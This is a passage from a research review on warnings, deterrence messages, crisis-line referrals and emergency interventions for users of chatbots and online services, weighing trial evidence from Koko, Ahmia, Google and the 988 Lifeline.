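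Sensitive-content screens are no better than other warnings at reducing distress. In *A nervous wait* (2023), Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister found that the screens made people anxious beforehand and didn't reduce their reaction to the pictures. One reason may be that warnings alert people to upsetting content without telling them how to cope with it. In *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025), some screens also told people to distract themselves or to reappraise the picture by thinking about it in a less upsetting way. People reported less distress after these screens than after ordinary ones. A second study, which randomly assigned people to get the distraction instruction or no instruction, found the same. The participants rated their own distress just after an instruction meant to lower it, so some may have reported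 what they thought the researchers wanted.

### The case for warnings as information

Many people expect warnings to work better than they do. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (2024), Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis surveyed 205 students in Germany and excluded seven who already knew the meta-analysis. Of the remaining 198, 48% believed a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% believed it would lead others to avoid it.

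These beliefs may be less mistaken than they look. A student who would skip one disturbing film a year could truthfully answer yes, but an experiment with a single reading passage would be unlikely to detect that behavior. The students were also fairly realistic about the drawbacks of warnings. Sixty per cent expected a warning to make them feel worse before they saw the material, and 37% thought it would worsen their reaction to the material itself, while 31% thought it would soften it. Even so, 83% wanted warnings before upsetting content.

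People may want warnings so that they can make an informed decision about what they see, even if the warnings don't improve their mood. Charles and colleagues call this individual agency and describe it as the main benefit claimed for warnings. It is also the usual purpose of warnings in the arts, where a work may be meant to disturb. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* gives the example of some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, for whom seeing images or names of the dead can violate strongly held cultural prohibitions. A warning lets them respect the prohibition, so it is useful even if it doesn't reduce distress among those who choose to look.

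This defence is a good one, but many warnings don't meet the standard it sets, because "this content may be distressing" doesn't tell people enough to make an informed choice. Charles and colleagues note that warnings in health settings often contain less information, to avoid upsetting people with the warning itself. Simister found that a brief description of the picture made people no more anxious before they saw it, and no more distressed by it, than the usual vague screen did.

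A vague warning might do harm. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) reports an experiment by Willems and colleagues in which 143 healthy adults watched a 12-minute film containing violence, sexual violence and a fatal car crash. Beforehand, one group read a detailed warning that described the violence and possible reactions to it, another read a vague warning that the film might be distressing, and the rest saw only an age restriction. Over the next three days, the vague-warning group recorded more unwanted memories of the film than the detailed-warning group. The age-restriction group had no such increase. Overall distress was similar in all three groups. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

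In the same experiment, participants in every group, including the one without a trigger warning, reported a strong sense of respect and autonomy. The warnings therefore can't have been the cause, though Setionago takes the result to mean that people appreciate warnings.

The meta-analysis expressed doubt that rewording would help, because earlier studies had found little difference between vague and specific warnings. The newer results mostly fit with that if detail affects whether people look, and perhaps what they remember, but not how upset they are at the time. A chatbot is well placed to give detailed warnings, since it can describe what it is about to write. For example, it could tell someone writing a novel with its help, "The next scene shows the brother's suicide. I can write it in full or go straight to the funeral." This gives the author much more information than a general notice,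 as well as an alternative.

People could also make such choices in advance, through settings. Ofcom's *Unlocking choice* (2025) reports that many British adults often come across content they consider harmful, yet very few use the controls platforms already provide. Most people therefore face the choice only when the material is in front of them, if at all.

### Pages that interrupt an action

Where a company puts a warning affects how easily people can ignore it. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) describes two designs based on Google's warnings about dangerous websites. One is a line of bold text and a red icon beside a search result, which people can scroll past. The other is a full page that appears after they click the result. It hides the button for continuing to the website until they click "Learn more", which also reveals an explanation of why an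 automated system flagged the site.

A gentler kind of warning asks people to reconsider before they post. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Twitter showed some users this prompt when its software considered their draft offensive. They cancelled 9% of these posts, revised 22%, and sent about 69% unchanged. Only 37% of the revisions were less offensive, so about 8% of the prompts led to a milder post.

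Some of those people would have changed their minds without a prompt. The study was an online experiment with two versions of the service, so it's better to compare users who got prompts with users who didn't. Users who received prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets overall, and the share of offensive replies to the tweets concerned also fell by 6%. The effect is small, but anyone could dismiss the prompt, and the effect extended to posts users wrote later.

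Trials of warnings about illegal sexual material have found stronger effects. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, set up a functioning men's fitness website with a fake advertisement for a pornography site that claimed to give free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Of the 528 people who clicked on the advertisement, some went straight to the pornography site's entrance. The others first saw a full-screen message saying that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, either as text or with a nine-second animation of a man being arrested. The message stayed on the screen until they responded to it.

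Of those who saw no message, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the text and 38% of those who also saw the animation. The text's 17-point effect is large for a single sentence. The further 5-point drop with the animation could easily be chance with groups of this size.

An earlier trial on the same website used an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Of the 100 people who saw no message, 73% tried to enter, compared with half of those who saw a message about police monitoring or the criminal law. Messages about harm had smaller effects that weren't statistically reliable, according to Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*.

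The main strength of these trials is that participants didn't know they were being studied. But the researchers could see only whether people clicked "enter" on a fake site, not whether they looked for a real one afterwards. The messages also worked partly by warning people that they could be caught, and a chatbot can't use that threat on someone who is only endangering themselves.

### Warnings on Pornhub, Google and the dark web

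Pornhub began showing British users a warning in February 2021 when they searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse, and added a chatbot called reThink in March 2022. The chatbot gave prewritten answers and pointed people to Stop It Now, an anonymous counselling service. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) found that in 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, the user saw only one. They suggest that these users may have been deterred.

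That may be true of many of them, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Pornhub supplied no data from before the warnings began, so nobody knows how many people would have searched only once without a warning. Some of the search terms were ambiguous. A session also lasted only as long as the browser kept its tracking cookie, so someone who came back in a private window would count as a new visitor who had seen a single warning.

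A temporary shutdown provides a better test of the chatbot, though not of the warning. Pornhub switched reThink off for most of July 2023, and about 0.088% of searches triggered the warning that month, compared with 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running. These searches had generally been becoming rarer, so the increase suggests that the chatbot had been deterring a few people. However, Pornhub had reworded its warning twice in the preceding weeks. After reThink returned in August, the rate was no different from when there had been only a warning, although that comparison is based on little data.

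Few people took up the offer of help. The 2.8 million displays led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 calls or chats, made by 46 people. Requests declined over time, faster than the number of displays did. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that people who kept seeing the chatbot had stopped paying attention to it.

Google shows its warning as a panel above the search results. Until February 2025, most countries' panels mainly told people where to report illegal images. Google then moved 11 regions to a version that warned of the consequences of searching for such material and put sources of help first. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared the change in those regions with the change elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Further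 searches for such material in the same session fell by 3.8 percentage points. Because the study compared the new panel with the old one, the effect of showing a panel rather than none could be larger. Some of the researchers work for Google.

About 0.73% of displays led to a click on a source of help. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that helplines in five countries also received significantly more traffic after the change.

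Their own study took place on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, where users are hard to trace. Ahmia blocks sexual searches and shows a warning instead of results. For 70 days in autumn 2025, it rotated nine messages about a free, anonymous self-help programme, and on every tenth day it chose among them at random for each search. One message described the programme neutrally. The other eight stressed the law, the harm to children, the user's ability to change or the user's own distress, with a negative and a positive version of each.

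On the random days, 12.2% of the neutral messages led to a click on a source of help. All eight other messages led to clicks more often. The most effective one said that searching for and viewing these images adds to the harm children suffer. Its odds of a click were 1.76 times those of the neutral message, which works out to a click rate of about 20%. The messages about shame, guilt and anxiety raised the click rate least.

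This is surprising for two reasons. In an earlier survey, people judged messages about their own distress and self-control to be the best at encouraging them to seek help. And according to reactance theory, an accusation should make people less willing to accept an offer from the accuser. Perhaps the accusation caught their attention and the offer of anonymous help gave them something to do about it. The differences between messages were modest, and trying the same approach on people who are thinking of harming themselves would be rash, since many already believe they are a burden to others.

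The share of searches that triggered a warning was about the same whichever message Ahmia was showing, including the messages that drew more clicks, and it did not clearly drop when the campaign began. Ahmia can't follow individual users, so some may have stopped while others tried more often.

### What makes people stop

The effort of getting past a warning is part of the explanation. A person curious about a blurred picture can see it immediately with one tap. The message on the fitness website covered the whole screen, and people had to respond to it before reaching an entrance page, where they had to decide again. But effort can't explain everything, because Google's panel required no action and left the search results available below it, yet changing its text slightly reduced further searches.

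It is harder to tell whether a warning page works by informing people or by delaying them. In the fitness website trials, the message always appeared on an extra page that the other participants did not see. A third group shown a blank page with a "continue" button would have shown how much of the effect came from the pause. Messages about harm had weaker results even though their pages interrupted people just as much, which suggests that the words mattered.

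The random days on Ahmia separate the effect of the wording from that of the interruption more cleanly. Every user got the same page and the same interruption, but click rates ranged from about 12% to 20% depending on the wording. Simister's screens all took one tap to remove, and people removed fewer of them when the text described what was underneath. In both cases, the useful wording gave specific information. Neither study rules out a separate effect from the pause, which may matter more than the wording for impulsive acts such as posting an insult.

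Whether users have something else to do seems to matter at least as much. About 0.02% of reThink's displays led to a visit to the counselling website, while 0.73% of Google's displays and 15.7% of Ahmia's during the campaign led to a click. On Pornhub, people could close the warning and watch something legal, which many did. On Google, they could scroll down. On Ahmia, the page had little except a survey and a link to the self-help programme. The three services have different users, and the anonymity of the dark web probably makes people more willing to click on such a link, so layout can't explain the whole difference, but it probably explains some of it. When Ahmia replaced a cluttered page with a simpler one centred on the programme, clicks rose from 8.7% to 12.2% even with the neutral message.

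An alternative also has to serve the person's purpose. Kimble, Flack and colleagues (2021), in *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, offered 355 American students a harmless passage in place of one describing physical and sexual assault, and over 96% read the distressing one anyway. On Twitter, by contrast, people revised their posts more than twice as often as they cancelled them, probably because revising still let them express their views.

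For a chatbot, this suggests that a page saying "This topic may be sensitive. Continue?" would mostly be a nuisance, because it is vague, takes one tap to dismiss, and offers no alternative except giving up. A user who asks about fasting for ten days might respond better to a notice that names the specific danger and offers to plan a shorter fast. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the trials above suggest that whether such a notice counts as a success would depend on its aim. Ahmia's campaign appears to have got people to click on help without stopping them from searching.

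### Reminders about time and about talking to a machine

Chatbots can also interrupt people who haven't asked for anything risky. They can suggest a break, as ChatGPT does, or remind users that they are talking to an AI. Like content warnings, both reminders let the user decide whether to continue, but they depend on the length of the conversation rather than its content.

There is very little direct evidence on whether content warnings and warning pages work. The nearest research concerns pop-up warnings on social media. OrthoAtlanta's *Can Warning Labels On Social Media Protect Teenagers?* (2026) reports that teenagers and young adults consistently told researchers that such warnings would reduce their use, which the researchers plan to test. One of the researchers, Grummon, said that well-designed labels on products such as tobacco and alcohol do change behaviour on average, but that a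 pop-up is different from a label that stays on a packet.

One reason to wait for that test is the example of the students who expected content warnings to make them avoid upsetting material. A break reminder also has most of the features of a notice that people click past. It takes one tap to dismiss, tells users little they don't know, and offers no alternative except stopping. Its effect would probably fade with repetition, as the effect of reThink's appeal did. In the reminder's favour, someone absorbed in a conversation may have lost track of the time, and "You've been chatting for three hours" is at least specific.

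Reminders that the user is talking to an AI mainly help people who have come to believe otherwise. One interviewee, U3, felt betrayed by a chatbot despite regarding it as a tool, so reminding such users what it is seems unlikely to weaken their attachment.

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI might also hurt them. A lonely person who has just confided something painful could hear "Remember, I'm only an AI" as the rejection that U2 felt. This is an inference from one man's account, and the harm hasn't been measured. But it is a reason to time reminders according to the conversation rather than a clock. A chatbot could give the reminder at the start, before there is anything to interrupt, or when the user says something that suggests they have forgotten.

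A company could test the effects of reminders by randomly varying whether and when users get each one. Its logs wouldn't show why people closed the chat, so it would also need to ask some of them, a few days later, how lonely they felt and whom they had talked to since.

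## Referrals to crisis lines and whether people use them

When a user mentions suicide, most chatbots refer them to a crisis line. In the simulated conversations in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, general-purpose chatbots did so 82.9% of the time when the user voiced suicidal thoughts and 96.7% of the time once the user had started planning. Companion apps did so only 5.4% of the time when the user voiced suicidal thoughts.

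Researchers know much less about whether users contact the crisis lines they are referred to. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues at the American service Crisis Text Line found no research on whether young people use the crisis resources that chatbots recommend (*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, 2026). AI companies can see who clicks on a helpline link, but outside researchers can't. For adults, the most direct evidence is the small survey by Ajmani and colleagues, in which nobody reported contacting a helpline, although not everyone had received a referral.

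The rest of the evidence comes from search engines, a peer-support app, a helpline's website and a study that prompted people by phone.

### A phone number on its own

Search engines have shown helpline notices for years. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, analysed ten months of suicide-related searches on Google and Bing by people in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Britain and the United States. People who saw a notice were about as likely to search for suicide again as people who didn't. This result is discouraging, but it's weak evidence about whether the notices work, because search records don't include phone calls and someone who has called a helpline may well keep searching.

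*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023) reports more hopeful results. The researchers placed advertisements on search results pages where the usual hotline banner probably also appeared. Many people clicked on the advertisements, and in one of the studies a high number then called the national hotline from the page that opened. Apparently, some people who ignore a standard banner will still call if something else gets their attention.

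People seem to follow referrals from a human counsellor fairly often. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (2023) surveyed 247 young users of krisenchat, a counselling service that works through messaging apps. Nearly half (48.6%) said they had contacted the person or service the counsellor recommended, and the rate did not clearly differ between therapists, school psychologists and parents. The respondents had chosen to talk to a counsellor and then answered a follow-up survey, so people would probably follow a chatbot's referrals less often.

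For ethical reasons, everyone in the randomised trials received some kind of referral or advice to seek help. The trials can therefore show whether adding something to a referral makes people more likely to use it, but not how many people call because of the referral itself.

### The Koko trial

In 2017, the peer-support app Koko flagged 1,580 users and showed them all a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. It randomly assigned 805 to go back to using the app as usual and asked the other 775 a further question: "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?"

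Anyone who answered "very likely" could continue. The others saw a menu of possible reasons for not using the services. Tapping a reason brought up a barrier reduction message, which responded to that reason in two or three sentences. Each message mentioned other users who had felt the same way and acknowledged that the worry had some merit. People who feared a visit from the police, for example, could read that this is extremely rare.

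Jaroszewski and colleagues found that only 21.8% of 325 people who answered a follow-up question said they were very likely to use the services. Among the rest, 53.1% chose "I just want to chat" as a reason, 42.5% didn't want anyone to call the police, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% didn't trust professionals, and 13.7% had no phone.

Five hours after the referral, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services.

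| | List and barrier question | List only |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 775 | 805 |
| Answered the follow-up | 325 | 327 |
| Said they had used a service | 159 | 130 |
| Share of those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Share of everyone flagged | 20.5% | 16.1% |

The first percentage leaves out everyone who didn't answer the follow-up. On this calculation, about one extra person used a service for every 11 who got the barrier question. The second percentage includes all flagged users and counts silence as a "no", which lowers both rates and reduces the gain to one extra person in 23. Neither calculation is quite right, because the first assumes that people who didn't answer had used the services as often as those who did, and the second assumes that none of them had. The true rates of use are probably in between.

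Nearly 59% of the flagged users didn't answer, which could have greatly affected the results. But the benefit would disappear only if non-answerers in the list-only group had used services about seven percentage points more often than non-answerers in the other group. That is possible, but Jaroszewski and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' non-answerers differed. People at high risk, the users who matter most, were slightly less likely to answer, so the results may be least informative about them.

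I would worry more about the self-report.

The app had just encouraged one group to use the services, which gave that group more reason to say they had. If about 15% of the people in that group who hadn't used a service said they had, that would account for the whole difference between the groups. "Try" is also vague, and for roughly two-fifths of those who said yes in each group, the trial has no record of which service they used.

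Even if the gain was real, the messages may not have caused it. Only one group was asked how likely they were to use the services, and being asked can prompt people to act. Jaroszewski and colleagues also found that people who explored more of the reasons on the menu were no more likely to use a service, and that it didn't matter which reasons they explored.

People's stated intentions only roughly predicted what they later reported doing. Of those who had said they were "very likely" to use a service, 69.0% reported using one, compared with 43.3% of those who hadn't said this. A user who turns down a referral may still follow it up a few hours later.

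### A Dutch test of the same idea

The Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention has an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month. Around 70% of them score in the severe range, yet fewer than one in ten go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

Van der Burgt and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The 612 people in the control group then read the website's general advice. The other 610 read a message written for the reason they had chosen, with a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors. Everyone then had to choose between buttons marked "exit" and "helpline".

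Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from a loss of about nine percentage points to a gain of about four, so the message probably didn't produce an immediate gain as large as the nine points reported on Koko.

The tailored message raised people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later by 0.22 points on a five-point scale. People who had rated themselves one point more likely at the start had 1.23 times the odds of choosing the helpline at the end. If the extra 0.22 points had the same effect, they would add only about one percentage point to the share who got in touch. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check this against actual contacts.

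About a third of each group chose the helpline, compared with the usual one in ten. The comparison is loose because these were volunteers who had stayed to the end. Still, both groups had thought about what was stopping them and then had to choose between leaving and getting help. Either step may increase helpline use more than the message itself does. That would also fit the Koko result, where only one group got the extra question.

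The two trials also addressed different reasons for not contacting a crisis line. The most common reason in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", chosen by 27% of those who finished. Koko's designers had deliberately avoided contradicting people who felt that way. The Dutch helpline did try to answer them, which may have given it a harder task.

### When the barrier isn't a misunderstanding

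Two researchers behind the Koko trial later helped test an automated tool that could repeat the barrier messages whenever someone seemed to need them. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) sent 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts up to six short surveys a day for two weeks. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, ResourceBot offered crisis services, asked what might stop them from using one, and responded to the answer.

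It went out 221 times to 36 people, who opened and submitted it 87% of the time. In the follow-up surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. Separate daily surveys recorded three uses of any crisis resource: one call to a crisis line, one group therapy session and one that the person couldn't identify.

The study was small and had no control group, so it can't show that ResourceBot had no effect. But participants' reasons for not using a service suggest why it might have failed. In 46% of the follow-up surveys, they said they hadn't thought a service would help, and in 42%, they said they had handled things on their own. A third had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average.

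A barrier reduction message can correct a mistaken belief about what happens on a call, but it can do much less for someone who has already called and found the call useless. Many chatbot users who decline a referral may be in that position, and repeating the phone number won't change their minds.

The study also shows why clicks are a poor measure of calls. Participants could open a list of services at any time, and on 199 occasions they selected one to read about. If an AI company ever publishes how many users click on its helpline links, that figure could be far higher than the number who speak to someone.

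### A short exercise, and a dispute over consent

In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) tested adding a short exercise before the referral. Young people who had posted crisis-related words on social media arrived at Koko's chatbot, and those who seemed to be at risk entered the experiment. One group received a crisis hotline number. The other first spent one minute naming their triggers, ways of coping and people they could talk to, and received a short safety plan that also included hotline details.

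The 374 participants again reported their own outcomes. Those who did the exercise felt less hopeless ten minutes later than those who got only the number, and were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources provided. But the exercise group had a plan as well as the number, so some may have meant that they used the plan.

The experiment caused a dispute because nobody had asked the participants whether they wanted to be in a study. They had accepted Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which mentioned research. Stony Brook University's ethics board decided that the university's part was not research on human subjects, because its staff only analysed anonymised data that Koko had collected. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, condemned testing unproven methods on people who might be suicidal. Koko's founder, Robert Morris, replied that a consent form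 at that moment would have driven many people away from help.

Morris has a point about the form, and the comparison group did receive what social media platforms normally offer. But few people read terms of service even when they aren't in crisis, so accepting them during one is hardly informed consent. An AI company that tests different crisis messages on its users will face the same objection.

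Consent may also affect the results. Participants in the Dutch trial and the ResourceBot study had agreed to take part, and neither study found more use of crisis services. The two Koko experiments enrolled users without asking them, and both reported gains. Volunteers may differ from the people a platform normally reaches. But Koko's founder also co-wrote both Koko experiments, and with only four studies it's impossible to separate the effect of consent from that of the founder's involvement.

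### Why a referral can feel like a dismissal

Some people turn to a chatbot because they don't want to talk to a person. A third of the respondents in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues had feared that other people would judge them, and 26% hadn't wanted to burden anyone. Using a crisis line means talking to a person, which these users were trying to avoid. On Koko, the most common reason for not using a crisis line was "I just want to chat", and a chatbot already provides that.

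Users interviewed by Tang and colleagues had more specific objections. U5, whose chatbot had told him to see a doctor after a remark about alcohol, felt "infantilized" because he obviously knew that doctors existed. He compared the advice to headache pill labels that tell people to seek medical help if the pain lasts more than three days, which he thought nobody does.

U1 avoided the American crisis line 988 because she feared that a call could bring the police to her door. She recalled that the service had once checked her location, which she felt invaded her privacy. She also objected to suggestions such as taking a walk outside, which did not account for her disability and could worsen her distress.

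These complaints call for different remedies. A chatbot could answer U1's fear of the police with accurate information and avoid suggesting walks to someone who has mentioned a disability. U5's complaint is harder to fix because the advice was correct but he already knew it, and the referral ended a conversation he valued.

Referrals can also contain wrong information. Zuromski and colleagues cite a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often couldn't give accurate information about them. Someone who finally decides to call may not try again if the number doesn't work.

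### The clinicians' case for referring anyway

The mental health professionals in the same study mostly supported referrals, though one said that a bare crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another, citing the principle of doing no harm, argued that any response might hurt a distressed person because nobody can predict how they will interpret it, but a referral at least points them to someone trained to help. A third said that a professional in the room can observe a person's mood in a way a chatbot can't.

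Therapists in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025) criticised chatbots for failing to connect a suicidal user to crisis services, not assessing the risk properly and not being directive enough. Only three of the seven chatbots they reviewed had given a specific phone number. Newer general-purpose chatbots are better at providing one. However, the therapists' wish for more direction conflicts with advice based on reactance theory.

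The clinicians' argument depends on crisis lines doing some good. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026) reviewed nine studies of telephone lines in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Lebanon. All nine found that callers' suicidal distress was lower afterwards. Several compared callers' distress before and after the conversation, which can't show how many would have calmed down anyway. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some improvement is likely whatever the counsellor says.

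Zuromski and colleagues, who work for a text service themselves, report evidence of less distress in the short term among people who use text services, and good ratings from young users. They report too little evidence to show that the services reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

The low ratings from ResourceBot's participants suggest the opposite, but the sample was skewed because the study recruited people who were still having suicidal thoughts and would have missed callers who had recovered. Coppersmith and colleagues also cite a national survey in which 23 of 388 people with serious distress had used 988. Only seven of the 23 said they were very likely to use it again. Together, these findings suggest that crisis lines often help people through the next few hours, but that many callers are disappointed.

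Showing a crisis line's number is justified because it takes little effort and some people may act on it. In the Koko trial, 16% of the people who got only a list used a service, even if everyone who didn't answer is counted as having ignored it. Some of them might have done so without the list. But the clinicians' argument doesn't justify ending the conversation, because a chatbot can give the number and keep talking.

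### From a phone number to a person

Ajmani and colleagues propose that chatbots should act as a bridge to other people. They draw on a model of behaviour change in which people first recognise a problem, then prepare to act, and only then act. Someone who tells a chatbot about a crisis has usually recognised the problem, but may not be ready to call the number the chatbot gives them.

The chatbot would therefore help the user prepare to contact someone. Besides giving a number, it might say, "Let's figure out one person you could reach out to", and help the user plan what to say. It could also suggest ways to calm down first. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge because it had steadied them enough to call their regular therapist in the morning.

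In the survey, 60% of respondents went on to do something that clinicians would recommend, if coping exercises are counted along with talking to a friend or seeking professional care. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have done so anyway. The approach also depends on the user having someone to turn to. One respondent said her boyfriend was her only support and also the person she was having problems with.

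Another risk is that a user could spend weeks using a chatbot to rehearse a conversation and never have it with a person. Ajmani and colleagues warn about this over-reliance and accept that a slow approach may be wrong for someone in immediate danger.

Offering a choice of services would be simpler. One clinician suggested asking users whether they would be more likely to use 988 or Crisis Text Line, because choosing reminds people that they have some control. The trials offer some support for listing text services first. ResourceBot's users asked 81 times for services they could text and 19 times for services they could call. On Koko, people reported using Crisis Text Line more than three times as often as a suicide hotline. A text line is also the closest human equivalent to a chatbot for someone who just wants to chat.

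Companies can also make helplines easier to contact. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines that users can reach through one-click messages. A chatbot could go further with a "warm handoff", connecting the user to a counsellor in real time. Zuromski and colleagues recommend research on this because nobody yet knows whether it would lead more young people to accept help, or what should happen when no counsellor is free.

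A clinician can also contact the user first. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026), 172 of the 650 people using a mental health chatbot triggered at least one risk alert within 30 days, mostly through their answers to a questionnaire. Clinicians typically tried to contact them within minutes and reached 73, or 42%. That is a good result for a group that might never have called anyone, although 44 of the 73 were already receiving mental health support, and some may not have wanted the call.

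Outreach of this kind requires the company to know who its users are, but many people confide in a chatbot because it feels anonymous. It could also make users' fear of police harder to ease. Koko could tell its users that crisis lines rarely send anyone to a caller's home, but a chatbot that can itself alert others would have to explain when it would do so.

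## Alerting emergency services, parents or trusted contacts

An involuntary emergency intervention means sending police or medical services to a person who has not agreed to it. It is more intrusive than any other protective intervention because it can bring strangers to the person's door and lead to a hospital stay. AI companies have only recently begun to alert other people about their users, so most of the evidence on how people react comes from American crisis lines, which have years of experience with these interventions.

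### How the 988 Lifeline decides

The non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health runs the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local crisis centres, under a federal contract. Its counsellors must ask everyone who gets in touch whether they have had recent thoughts of suicide and whether they have harmed themselves that day. According to Leigh, Latty and colleagues in *The Problem with 988*, if the person answers yes to either question, the counsellor makes a fuller assessment, asking how much they want to die, whether they have begun to act on a plan, whether they are capable of carrying it out, and what support they have.

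988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* sets two conditions for contacting emergency services. Serious harm must be imminent or already under way, and the counsellor and caller must have been unable to agree on a less invasive plan, such as going to an urgent care clinic or asking a relative to come over. Since 2024, centres have also had to look for alternatives to a 911 call, such as mobile crisis teams, which visit people in person.

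Next, according to *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey* (Fichter, 2024), the counsellor usually keeps the caller talking while a colleague phones 911. Help may also go to someone who falls silent after describing an immediate plan, since the counsellor can no longer ask for their agreement. Counsellors can't see exactly where a caller is, but in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to locate the phone.

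### How often it happens

CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports Vibrant data suggesting that about 1% of callers receive an involuntary intervention. The data cover nearly 2 million calls between 2019 and 2023, many of them from before the 988 number launched, and only some centres supplied data. Vibrant's research director accepted that the numbers might change if every centre reported. The data also don't show how many of the interventions involved police rather than paramedics.

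The average rate of involuntary intervention is reassuring for someone who calls about loneliness, but much less so for someone with a plan to die. Among callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk, a quarter received an involuntary intervention and another quarter agreed to one. The network handled more than 400,000 calls in a single July, so even a 1% rate would mean that about 4,000 callers had help sent against their wishes that month.

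Leigh and colleagues think that 988 understates its use of emergency services. They cite a 2022 study in which crisis lines in 21 states sent police in response to an average of 3.6% of calls, with a high of 17.3% in one state. But that study included lines outside the 988 network and didn't separate visits that callers wanted from visits they refused, so it doesn't contradict the 1% figure. It does suggest that a caller's chance of meeting the police depends heavily on where they live. Leigh and colleagues tried to get better data through freedom-of-information requests. The federal agency that oversees 988 replied two years after the first request but provided no figures on emergency interventions.

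### The case for a last resort and the case for abolition

988 Lifeline mainly argues that a suicidal person's refusal of help may not reflect a settled wish. Suicidal people tend to be ambivalent until the end, and someone who calls a suicide prevention line has shown that part of them wants help. Extreme distress also narrows people's thinking, so they may not see another way to stop the pain. Psychosis or drugs can impair their judgement further.

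The same document concedes to critics that the value of a police response for preventing suicide is questionable, and it requires counsellors to learn that such visits can end in injury or death. A visit can also cause trauma and shame, and discourage people from seeking help again. Some people are billed for an ambulance and a hospital stay, which is a particular problem if money troubles contributed to the crisis. 988 Lifeline gives good reasons to doubt a refusal of help, but no figures on how many people survive because someone came. Such figures would be hard to get, because no ethics board would let researchers randomly withhold help from people at imminent risk of dying.

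Leigh and colleagues want crisis lines to stop intervening without consent. Their report was partly funded by Trans Lifeline, a hotline for transgender people. They argue that the practice takes control away from people whose crisis often comes from having too little of it, and that it exposes them to violence, especially if they are Black, disabled or LGBTQ. They also cite research in which professionals' assessments predicted suicide no better than chance. That research is a strong objection to sending police because of what a caller might do next week, but a much weaker one when a caller says they have just swallowed a bottle of pills, since the counsellor no longer has to predict whether they will attempt suicide.

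The report's own evidence is 210 survey responses and 26 interviews. The researchers first spread the survey through social media and word of mouth, and discarded 171 responses from that round, many of them fraudulent. They then sent it only to people in networks they knew. About half the respondents were trans, and the recruitment rules ensured that at least half were people of colour. The sample includes groups that other studies often miss, but it can't show how common an experience is among callers in general.

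Only 17 respondents had experienced an emergency response during a hotline call. Eleven had agreed to it, five had not, and one was unsure. Eleven rated the response as helpful and 12 rated it as harmful, so at least six rated it as both.

Consent seems to have made a large difference. Five people had not agreed to the response, five rated it very unhelpful, and five reported a trauma reaction such as flashbacks or disturbed sleep. These were almost certainly the same five people, because the three counts also match in each of the four subgroups that Leigh and colleagues report separately. Nearly everyone who had agreed found the response at least somewhat helpful. With so few people, this is only a hint, and those who hadn't agreed may have been in greater danger or been treated more roughly. The survey also couldn't include people who died because help didn't come or who died after it came.

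### Whether to tell the caller

When crisis counsellors send help without a caller's consent, some tell the caller it is coming, while others learn in training never to mention it. Fichter and a collaborator surveyed 47 counsellors from 20 American crisis centres in summer 2023, recruiting them through social media posts and direct messages, mostly on LinkedIn. Counsellors at seven 988 centres said they told callers in all or many cases, and counsellors at three others said they did not always do so. At two centres, colleagues gave opposite accounts of what their employer expected.

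The main reason not to tell callers that help is on its way is that they may hang up, which would leave them alone when they are most at risk. They may also hurry to kill themselves before anyone arrives, and some threaten to do so if the counsellor calls for help. Even at centres that favour openness, some counsellors make exceptions in such cases.

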